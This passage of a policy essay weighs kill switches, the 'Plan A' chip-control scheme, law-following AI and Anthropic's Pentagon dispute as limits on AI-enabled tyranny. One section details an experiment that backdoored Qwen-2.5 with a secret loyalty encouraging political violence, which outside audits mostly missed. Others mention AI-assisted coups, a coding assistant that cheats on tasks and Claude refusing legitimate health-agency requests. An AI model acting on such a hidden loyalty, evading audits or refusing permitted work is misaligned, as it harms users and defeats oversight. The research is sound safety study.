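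The legal basis was also new. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a leading AI model, according to *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Lawyers still disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an "export". Anthropic could have asked a court to decide but chose to work with the government. On 26 June, the government let the company give Mythos 5 to a small set of vetted users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

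Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recently argued that the government should have this kind of power, with guardrails against arbitrary use. Hendrix (2026) reports in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Amodei called for mandatory testing of models by a qualified third party two days before the order. The government then used the power without the guardrails. Rozenshtein concluded that disputed facts and open political hostility to Anthropic made the episode the kind of abuse Amodei had warned against, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

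Calling this tyranny would be a stretch. The order did not single out the administration's critics, it ended after 18 days, and it addressed a real security question. Fable came back only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards, according to Astral Codex Ten. But the episode supports Vipra's claim about dependence, because people in allied countries lost a tool they used for work and had nobody to appeal to. Some of them were defending computer networks against the same attacks that worried the administration. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, concluded that the shutdown hurt these defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

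The June order was not enforced through chips, and anyone running a downloaded model on their own machines could carry on. If those machines had needed American licences, Commerce could have stopped them too. It could also have cut off one country or one data centre and spared the rest. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has only blunt tools and no proportionate remedies. More precise tools would have done less damage in June, but the order was hard to sustain partly because it hurt so many people at once. Cutting off a single newspaper or a single small country would provoke far fewer complaints.

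### What the kill-switch bill would allow

Rozenshtein wants Congress to write proper rules, and the AI Kill Switch Act is one attempt. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Lieu argues that AI systems can "go rogue" and that the government needs clear authority and procedures for shutting them down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). There is public support for action on AI. In a poll cited by Lisa Klaassen and Frazier, half of American adults said AI development should be paused.

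The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to be able to stop such a system or cut off particular users. If the Secretary of Homeland Security decided that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to do either or both, as long as the response was proportionate. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement, and the president can fire all three.

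*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the kill switch as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Some of its triggers require harm, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but an AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend would also count as an incident, even without harm. A coding assistant that cheats on a task arguably pursues such a goal.

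The appeals process would be slow compared with the order itself:

| Stage | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Order | Takes effect without a judge's approval, and the bill sets no expiry date |
| Petition to the Secretary | Within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile |
| The Secretary's answer | Within five days, and silence counts as a refusal |
| Appeal to a federal court | The company must file within 60 days of the order, but the court has no deadline for ruling |
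| Report to Congress | Required, but Congress's approval is not |

Suppose a Secretary invented an incident on the Friday before a presidential election and ordered a popular AI system to shut down. The company could petition that evening, and the Secretary could wait until the following Wednesday, the day after the vote, to answer.

The bill also requires companies to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the system's terms of service. As written, the Secretary could order a suspension only after declaring an incident, but companies would still have to build a tool for cutting off named people and keep it ready.

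In other respects the bill is narrower than the power the government used in June. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so a partner's demonstration of a weakness would probably not count as an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not cover the breach that preceded it, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would also not cover AI that the army built for its own use, since an army has no customers or revenue. But it would leave export controls available, so officials who could not find an incident could try to use those controls as they did in June.

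A company that believes an order is corrupt could still disobey it. Doing so for as long as the June shutdown lasted would bring fines of up to $360 million, and the Attorney General could take the company to court, but a judge would hear both sides. This gives the company some room to resist. With an embedded off-switch, the models would stop when the licences ran out, regardless of what the company or the judge thought.

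Chips are only one place to put a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes options that range from blocking one internet address to disconnecting a single chip or an entire data centre. It advises officials to identify the source of an incident, the least disruptive intervention that would stop it, and who has technical control over that intervention. This advice would help an honest official avoid another worldwide blackout, but it would do little to stop a dishonest one unless somebody outside the executive branch had to approve the official's conclusions first.

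The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected chair of their caucus, wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

### How Plan A is supposed to prevent a dictatorship

The *AI Kill Switch Act* and the June order leave the president's own power over AI untouched. Plan A, the course of action in *AI 2040*, is much more ambitious. The AI Futures Project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, had two endings, an AI takeover and a global dictatorship, and Plan A is meant to avoid both.

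Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, expects one company to win the AI race if nobody intervenes. That company might gradually merge with the most ambitious parts of its government, be seized by the government, or overthrow it. Ordinary people would have little say in any of these cases, which is the danger the plan addresses.

Under Plan A, described in Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would agree in the late 2020s to regulate AI jointly. The two governments would first take control of the supply of new chips through the few companies that design and make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and searches for large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. All these chips would go to licensed data centres that auditors from both countries could inspect.

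Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either government halt them at any time. Until that was ready, the governments would rely on cruder switches. Each side could shut down the other's AI and would expect the same in return, so the plan compares the arrangement to nuclear deterrence and calls it "mutually assured compute destruction".

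If the deal began with today's stock, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be equivalent to about 300,000. The AI Futures Project calculates that a state would need more than a decade to turn such a hidden supply into a decisive advantage over its rival. That estimate concerns superintelligence, and a secret police force would need less computing power.

The plan also includes measures to spread power out. Both governments would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace, so that neither could get far ahead. Companies could keep their weights but would have to publish the research behind them, so any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. Other countries would receive data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth in return for joining. The plan projects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have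 at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Progress would take a decade instead of a year or two, giving legislatures time to pass laws protecting their own power.

### A deal with no way to settle disputes

*AI 2040* gives an example of how the two governments would handle a disagreement. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American regulators think it should be banned. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban on both sides. In the scenario, governments generally ban whatever most countries consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

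*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, calls this half a deal. The proposal details how each side could wreck the other's AI industry but gives no procedure for settling a dispute before it comes to that. Treaties normally exist to replace this kind of conflict with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. The critic suspects the omission is deliberate, because two parties need a tiebreaker, and any tiebreaker acceptable to Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

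The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it seems. A nuclear power can see a launch on radar, and its rival knows that it can. There is no such signal when an AI project is getting out of hand, and experts would disagree about whether it was. Leaders would therefore have to worry that the other side might halt the chips for some other reason. Suppose two economies are the same size, and a mutual halt would reduce the first's output by 30% and the second's by 10%. The second economy would then be 29% larger than the first. These figures are invented, but they show why a ruler who cared mainly about relative power might want to trigger a halt.

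Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that he and his co-authors had debated how much structure to impose, and that they would happily adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thinks that even muddling through, with open research and mutual deterrence, would greatly improve on the present situation. The critic answered that the lack of structure might prevent the deal, because leaders would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite one from their greatest rival. Nobody in the exchange produced a procedure that both governments would accept.

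Kokotajlo and the critic came closer to agreement on whether China would want a deal. The critic put the American lead at perhaps eight months, was unsure whether it would grow or shrink, and thought fear was unlikely to make a rising power accept such an invasive treaty. Kokotajlo conceded that China would have weaker reasons to sign if it caught up, but added that America would have stronger ones, and the critic agreed.

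Mutual deterrence would do very little to protect people from a tyrant in their own country. If an American president used AI to crush opponents at home, China could stop this only by shutting down American chips and losing its own. It is hard to see why China would give up its chips to protect American democracy, or why the United States would do the same for Chinese dissidents.

### Who could read the conversations

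To check that nobody was training forbidden models, governments would need to see what the chips were doing. According to the critique, Plan A would route the work through data centres where optical taps let governments read it as plain text. The critique predicts that nearly all business, engineering and politics will involve AI by then, so a government that misused the taps could read almost anything.

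Plan A does include some privacy protection. For a limited amount of consumer use, companies would keep no record of what people asked or what the AI answered. The plan's limits on inference, in H100 equivalents, are as follows:

| Protection for users | Worldwide limit |
|---|---|
| No records kept | 100,000 |
| No records kept in most cases, with some chance of retention | 100 million |
| No such protection | 100 billion |

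The limit on fully private use is one millionth of the limit on unprotected use and about 0.5% of the compute that exists today. People who distrusted the official systems would also have fewer alternatives, because after 2030 the plan bans new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

To support his claim that this is ordinary regulation, Alexander compares the plan's chip rules to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that sell them have to register and accept inspections. Pharmacists record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Alexander, a doctor, finds the system extremely annoying and blames it for occasional shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and the rules haven't turned America into a police state. He guesses that Plan A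 would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory burden.

He also thinks critics overlook how much surveillance already exists. Banks report suspicious customers to the government. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen employees had earlier debated whether to report the killer's ChatGPT conversations to the police. The company's leaders had decided not to. In January, the Trump administration introduced identity checks on chip buyers and their customers, and hardly anyone called the checks dystopian.

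The comparison with medicines is a good answer to objections to registering factories, and it even includes a database about individuals that governments have mostly not abused. But no official can make the pills already in a patient's cupboard stop working, and a prescription reveals much less than years of conversations with an AI adviser. Alexander's list of ways the plan would reduce freedom covers heavier regulation, a possible tax on consumer hardware and the loss of new open-weight models. It leaves out the features most useful to a tyrant, the taps and the power to halt chips.

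Kokotajlo argues that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer countries and companies would have advanced AI and the public would know less about its training. He also says Plan A would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private use. This is a large concession, because it means the plan does not need its tight limits on privacy.

Other participants argued about how much the plan would change. One pointed out that the American government could already, in theory, spy on conversations with any model that runs on a big company's servers. Another replied that the government currently has to compel a company to hand over records and give a reason, whereas direct access to the hardware would remove that step. The critic added that open-weight models protect even people who never use them, much as widespread encryption does, because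 anyone can move to a private system if they need to. But when asked, the critic said the chance of such models remaining available without Plan A was pretty low. Both agreed that the ban on open-weight models would be a loss, but they still disagreed about how much of it to blame on Plan A.

### Keeping the controls and dropping the protections

The most fundamental objection applies to more than this one proposal. For any plan that avoids both dangerous AI and concentrated power (Plan X), there is usually a similar plan, X*, that has the same controls but protects only the governments and companies carrying it out. Those governments and companies would be better off with X*. One commenter therefore asked why China would agree to Plan A when it could have Plan A without the privacy rules.

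It helps to go through the plan and ask which parts the two governments would need for their own bargain:

| Part of Plan A | Who benefits most | Would the US–China deal fail without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered factories and data centres | Both governments | Yes |
| Power to halt each other's chips | Both governments | Yes |
| Enough monitoring to detect forbidden work | Both governments | Yes |
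| Ban on new open-weight models | Both governments | No, according to Kokotajlo |
| Published research | Rival companies and the public | Not if the governments showed each other the research privately |
| Private use of AI | Ordinary users | No |
| Chips and AI for other countries | Those countries | No, according to Alexander |

People with good intentions may propose removing protections against tyranny. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one person who feared human extinction proposed that Chinese officials work permanently in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones, while the law kept advanced research from the public. The commenter's only aim was safety, but the proposal would remove one of the plan's main defences against a secret seizure of power. Kokotajlo worried that it would restrict speech and make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but said he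 was open to it if there were enough political support and some way to limit the harm.

He also accepts that Washington and Beijing could start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version. He replies that they could do the same under any other plan, and asks whether the critics have a better way to stop governments from becoming authoritarian. The plan's defenders add that concentration of power comes in degrees, and a group of governments, some of them democratic, is much less bad than a single global dictator. The commenter who raised the objection thinks only Plan S, a far longer halt to AI development, could avoid the problem. Kokotajlo allows that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

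Astral Codex Ten similarly concedes that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and never require companies to publish their research. Alexander isn't confident that foreign competition would make up for this, because the United States can order foreign companies to block American users, and in practice they comply. But he expects governments to impose most of Plan A's restrictions anyway, for worse reasons and without its benefits. He thinks anyone who rejects the plan should explain how else to stop one company or government from ending up with everything.

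The two sides compare Plan A with different alternatives. Its defenders compare it with a race they expect to end in dictatorship or extinction within a few years. If they are right, even imperfect protections are worth having. Critics compare it with a future in which AI is powerful but nobody can yet shut all of it down. They would rather keep today's obstacles to a shutdown, including slow courts and uncooperative companies, than rely on promises that those with the power to shut AI down can later withdraw.

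A protection would be harder to drop if somebody with power over the chips would lose from its removal. One commenter suggested that European governments sharing an AI system would insist on strict auditing, because none would want the others to read its secrets, and that private customers might then benefit from the same safeguards. Those governments could better defend the safeguards if the chips also needed their signatures. But Alexander describes the other countries in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who could object if the two great powers dropped the protections but could not stop them.

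## The case for putting the limits in AI models and institutions instead

Unlike a chip, an AI model can sometimes tell from its instructions whether a list names missing children or protesters, and it can refuse the job. Forethought and some legal scholars would therefore put most of the limits in the models themselves, and in the companies and governments that use them. These limits need no new hardware and give nobody the power to switch off other people's data centres. But someone can always retrain a model or rewrite a company's rules, and that person is often someone the limits are meant to stop.

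### Models that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should obey their users only within the law. It defines agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and it calls an agent without this legal limit an "AI henchman". A henchman might still obey the law most of the time, but only when breaking it would probably do its user more harm than good.

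Older plans for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because today's models can read statutes and court rulings directly. They prefer the law to a list of moral principles because elected legislatures made it and courts can settle disputes about what it means. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study, notes that the proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency, which has always assumed that people who act for others remain answerable for their own crimes.

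The proposal matters most for governments, where penalties after the fact are weakest. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The warden, annoyed by a disrespectful remark, forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same thing in a state with strong legal immunity, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a "person" under the civil-rights statute and the staff who withheld the medicine believed the note.

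Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, adds that officials can hope for pardons and have far more resources than the people who sue them. The participants disagreed about how well liability would work against private companies, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

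O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore test agents before a government could use them in sensitive roles, and bar any that scored too low. They suggest that courts could also cancel directives that came from an AI henchman. They are sceptical of the simplest alternative, forbidding governments to use AI agents at all, because citizens would miss out on better services, officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and rival countries might keep using them.

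Forethought wants similar rules in model specs, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. The rules would have models refuse to help with coups. Models that do AI research would also refuse to plant secret loyalties or get around security, which would make it harder for a chief executive to use current models to corrupt the next generation. Developers have made a start, since O'Keefe and colleagues found that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law.

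The biggest gap in the proposal is that rulers can change the law. If a statute requires reports on dissidents, a law-following model will write them, perhaps more thoroughly than a reluctant clerk would. The Cambridge workshop discussed this kind of danger as "perfect enforcement". The proposal therefore protects well against a president who orders something plainly illegal, but much less against one who packs the courts and then rewrites the statutes.

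Existing law may also have gaps that matter only when AI is used. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, the rules that let a detective read one suspect's public posts as ordinary police work may also let an AI system read everyone's, every day.

In a constitutional crisis, it may be unclear whose orders are lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion that military AI could either follow its best interpretation of the law or stay out of the crisis and leave it to human soldiers. Staying out is safe only if all the systems do it. In Davidson's example, 10% of the army's AI was enough for a coup because the other 90% did nothing.

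### What an audit can find

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it to behave differently. Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger showed how little this takes in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a model that anyone can download, on about 60,000 invented conversations each. They wanted the model to encourage political violence, sabotage or terrorism if the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. Many of the conversations involved a different politician or a user without extreme views, and in these the model learned to refuse.

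The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it, at all three model sizes. When the researchers substituted another politician, it appeared at most once in 100 conversations. The models' answers to ordinary requests hardly changed. A cruder backdoor, in which a fixed phrase produced a fixed reply, took fewer than 1,000 training examples. The same kind of training could remove a model's refusals, so a model will keep following the law only as long as everyone with access to its weights wants it to.

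Lamerton and Roger then tried to catch their own models using five techniques for questioning them from outside, such as asking a model directly, writing the start of its answer, or letting it write both sides of a conversation. They tried each technique 30 times on each model and varied how much the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate for any technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
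| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and what triggers this one | 0% |
| Who benefits, but not what triggers it | 17% |

They also ran Petri, an automated AI auditor, which could not reliably tell the disloyal models from untouched ones at any of these levels. Given both the politician's name and the trigger, Petri drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits. But the smallest untouched model also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time under the same pressure, so even these results were hard to interpret.

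An auditor could in principle test every plausible beneficiary with every plausible trigger. Testing 50 politicians with 100 triggers, at 20 audits per pair, would take 100,000 audits of a single model. Lamerton and Roger consider this brute-force approach impractical and suggest starting with the most likely suspects.

Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had another AI model read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how worrying they were. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, seven got the highest rating, and five of those were in fact poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of those was poisoned. A single correct detection would be enough to start an investigation. But about 4% of such samples from the more diluted set would contain no poisoned conversations, and a skilled attacker might write training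 data that looks innocent. The auditor also has to receive the data the company actually used, which is hard to ensure if the person who hands it over also planted the loyalty.

These experiments used small models and few trials, and they tested only auditors who could not look inside the model. Earlier studies that examined models' internal workings did find hidden objectives, though nobody knows whether those methods would work against someone who had prepared for them. The results weaken the case for certifying a military AI by interviewing it, but they don't show how much a thorough inspection could achieve.

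### Checks inside the company

Forethought recommends security that holds even against a company's own senior executives. This could mean requiring several other people to approve before anyone, including the chief executive, can copy the weights, start training the next model or use a version without safeguards. The company would keep a record of each approval. These rules cost little compared with redesigning a chip, and they directly address the risk that a chief executive secretly trains a model to serve the executive's own interests.

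The approvers, however, usually work for the person they are supposed to restrain. In the earlier arithmetic about key holders, a single event that captured all of them mattered more than their number. A chief executive who can dismiss every approver at once could cause such an event. And if AI has already replaced most of the staff, some approvers may be models that the chief executive controls.

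Facebook's Oversight Board is a discouraging precedent. The company set it up in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for content decisions and eventually committed over $200 million to it. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Stanger (2026) concludes in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that such a body can examine only what the company permits, and only while the company tolerates it.

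Outside approvers would be harder to dismiss. Forethought wants legislatures as well as executives to employ people who understand frontier AI, and governments to write its recommended safeguards into law and procurement contracts. A leader could still remove many of these safeguards. But Forethought points out that leaders may only think of seizing power when they see an easy opportunity, and that people who don't yet know who will hold power have good reason to agree on restraints. That argument is strongest early on, as it was for chips that need several countries' signatures.

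### Anthropic and the Department of War

A 2026 dispute tested what happens when a company's terms of use prohibit something a government wants to do. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Their terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other uses, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

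No technical measure enforced these prohibitions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes them as a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see what the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had it.

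In the autumn of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Hegseth then signed formal designations under two laws.

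The Department argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. It said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But Under Secretary Emil Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or change the model during an operation, citing an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive mission. Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military cannot plan properly if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

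Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that current law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to a particular operation and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Lin also found the alleged threat hard to reconcile with an email in which Michael told Anthropic, the day after the designation, that "we are very close here" on a contract. She struck down one designation, the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the Department could choose any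 supplier it liked.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law is broader and, in the majority's reading, covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the judges noted that it shapes every new version through training and that the Department cannot use old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

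Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

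The terms were a poor restraint on the government. The Department could have broken them without Anthropic's knowledge. When it no longer wanted them, it could also go elsewhere, because a government can choose the supplier with the loosest terms when suppliers compete. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at around the time of the ban.

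The terms still had some effect. The Department had to make its demand openly enough for newspapers to report it and judges to examine it, and it gave itself up to six months to remove Claude from its systems. Both the publicity and the delay might hinder a would-be autocrat who needed to act quickly.

The dispute also shows how a company's terms differ from law-following AI. A perfectly law-following model would satisfy a demand for "all lawful uses", because it would refuse only unlawful ones. Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because the law might allow too much of it. A company's rules can prohibit uses that the law allows, but then a private company is deciding what an elected government may do.

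Trained refusals can restrain an official more directly than terms can. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests, and Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem. The refusals showed that a model can turn down a government agency's requests without anyone at the company intervening. But if the appeals court's reasoning survives, the Pentagon could perhaps treat such refusals as a supply-chain risk too, since they also deny a function. That argument would seem to apply even more strongly to a chip that stopped working without a foreign signature.

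### Sharing access and giving the weights away

The limits described so far depend on somebody saying no. Another approach is to make sure that a would-be tyrant's opponents have AI of their own. Forethought recommends that companies give several independent institutions access to their best models, and tell outsiders what those models can do and how the companies use their computing power. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup.

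Buying from several suppliers gives only limited protection against secret loyalties. If five companies each provide a fifth of an army's AI, a secret loyalty in one company's model reaches 20% of the systems, twice what Davidson thinks would be enough if the rest stood aside. To stop those systems, the other four-fifths would have to resist, and the army would have to accept machines that might fight each other.

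Whoever grants access can usually withdraw it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one company made the decision without any public say. Giving the best AI to fifty organisations protects against a coup much better than giving it to one, but the protection is weaker if the same company can cut them all off.

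Open weights remove that dependence because nobody can reliably take back a model once people have downloaded it. This is why critics of Plan A objected to its ban on new open-weight models.

The drawback is that a dictator can download the same file. The secret police can strip out its refusals, as Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests, and run it on the sixteen H100s that a provincial force could afford. The developer cannot revoke the copy or find out about it. Equal access to weights also does not give equal power, because a ministry with 100,000 chips can run thousands of times as many copies as a newspaper with sixteen.

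In a September 2026 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Stanger takes a position between open weights and company control. She argues that the architecture of AI systems works as a constitution because it determines who may use them, on what terms, and what right users have to leave. The same firm often trains the model, owns the machines it runs on and can change the rules of access at will. She calls this arrangement authoritarian in structure, even though the people in charge may be decent, because the structure will outlast them.

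Moving AI onto people's own computers doesn't necessarily help. Nvidia and Microsoft have announced a chip for laptops that can run a model with 120 billion weights. If the seller can still change what the model is permitted to do, the seller keeps control of it even when it runs on the customer's computer.

Stanger would require four things instead:

- Users prove who and where they are before they get the most dangerous capabilities, and everything else stays open to all.
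- Operators can prove what their machines are running without being able to read what users do.
- Many local organisations run the systems and connect them through shared standards.
- Users can take their accumulated history to another provider, as they can a telephone number.

Stanger considers the last one the most important, because people who can leave have some power over those who govern them. The operators, which could include public libraries, would each run a modest AI with capped computing power. Each AI would be retired after, say, three years unless a local board renewed it. Stanger estimates that the first 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and a national system $50 billion to $75 billion over five. The national system's yearly cost would be about 2% of what the industry spends annually on infrastructure.

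Stanger's main evidence comes from Taiwan, where 447 citizens, chosen to match the population, deliberated online about deepfake scams before the government changed the law. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, says trust in government rose from about 9% in 2014 to over 70% by 2020. This is encouraging for public consultation, but it doesn't show that a federation of library AIs would survive a hostile government, which could cut the libraries' budgets or close them. Stanger's plan seems better suited to limiting companies and to preserving some independent AI for citizens while they can still use it.

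### The alternatives side by side

The table includes chips that need several signatures, for comparison.

| Limit | Whom it restrains best | Who can remove it | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | Officials who use AI but cannot retrain it | Anyone with the weights, or anyone who can change the law | Refusal of some legitimate work | Claude refused some of a health agency's requests, but no such model has faced a coup |
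| Audits for secret loyalties | Company insiders | Leaders who withhold access or data | Auditors' time and exposure of company secrets | Questioning from outside mostly failed, and checks of training data did better |
| Several approvals inside a company | A lone executive or engineer | Whoever can dismiss the approvers | Slower work | Facebook ignored its own board in 2025 |
| A supplier's terms | A customer that keeps its promises | The customer, by changing supplier | Lost business, and uncertainty for the customer | The Department of War dropped Anthropic |
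| Shared access | A small group that wants the best AI to itself | Whoever grants the access | More people who could misuse it | Little direct evidence |
| Open weights | Companies and governments that might cut users off | Nobody, once copies have spread | Dictators get the model too | Downloaded models kept working when Anthropic switched its own off in June 2026 |
| Chips that need several signatures | Anyone whose chips require them | Someone who breaks the chip or captures enough key holders | Years of development, and a switch that others could abuse | No finished product |

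Open weights are the only one of these limits that nobody can take away, but they also help a tyrant most directly. The others mostly work well against people below the top of an organisation but poorly against whoever runs it.

### Where a chip would help

Hardware could make several of these limits harder to remove. In the simplest case, a ministry uses a law-following model, but testing it before deployment is of little use if officials can retrain it the following week. Attestation could let an outside inspector confirm that the ministry was running the version that passed. With controlled deployment, officials would never get the weights in a form they could edit. O'Keefe and colleagues list rules built into AI chips as one way to enforce their proposal.

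Hardware could also make audits more reliable. Checking the training data worked best in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, but auditors need the real data to do it. If the training chips signed a fingerprint of everything they processed, auditors could tell whether a chief executive had given them a cleaned-up copy. They would still have to find any poisoned data themselves.

A company's chips could be designed to block a large training run unless people outside the firm had also signed. The chief executive would find it much harder to dismiss a regulator or a foreign government than a colleague. This would turn the company's internal rule into a small version of the multi-party schemes described earlier, with the same problems, including holders who have bad reasons for refusing to sign.

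Hardware could have addressed some of each side's fears in the Pentagon dispute. Attestation could have shown the Department that nobody had altered Claude since the Department's own security tests, and shown Anthropic that nobody had retrained it. It would not have shown Anthropic whether the Department was surveilling Americans. To prevent that, the model would have had to recognise the surveillance and refuse to help, and the chips would have had to block any other model. Anthropic would then have held something close to the veto over military operations that Hegseth accused it of wanting. A democratic government has good reason not to give a supplier that power, so a legislature would probably have to write the rules and someone other than the supplier would have to hold the keys.

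Open weights are the hardest to combine with chips that run only approved models, because the owners of those chips cannot freely run the models they download. The restriction stops a ministry from loading a more obedient model, but it also stops an opposition party from loading one the ministry dislikes.

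## Can a chip resist a state that has it in its hands?

A ministry that can't load the model it wants may try to alter the chips. It owns them, keeps them in its own building, and can give its engineers years to work on them. Sceptics conclude that a determined government will always defeat limits built into hardware. Recent attacks on existing chips partly support this view, but most broke protections that the makers never meant to withstand an attack by the chip's owner. Much depends on whether an attacker has to repeat the work on every chip, and on whether anyone remains who would notice the tampering.

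### Who would attack, and how

Samar Ansari's survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting. They would mostly look for flaws in the firmware or the licence check, or disguise forbidden work as permitted work. Signed firmware and secure boot can in principle counter them.

Well-funded private groups in countries that leave them alone are more capable, and could also attack the hardware of selected chips. Using equipment sold on the open market, they can infer a chip's secret keys from its power use, or disturb its voltage so that a check gives the wrong result.

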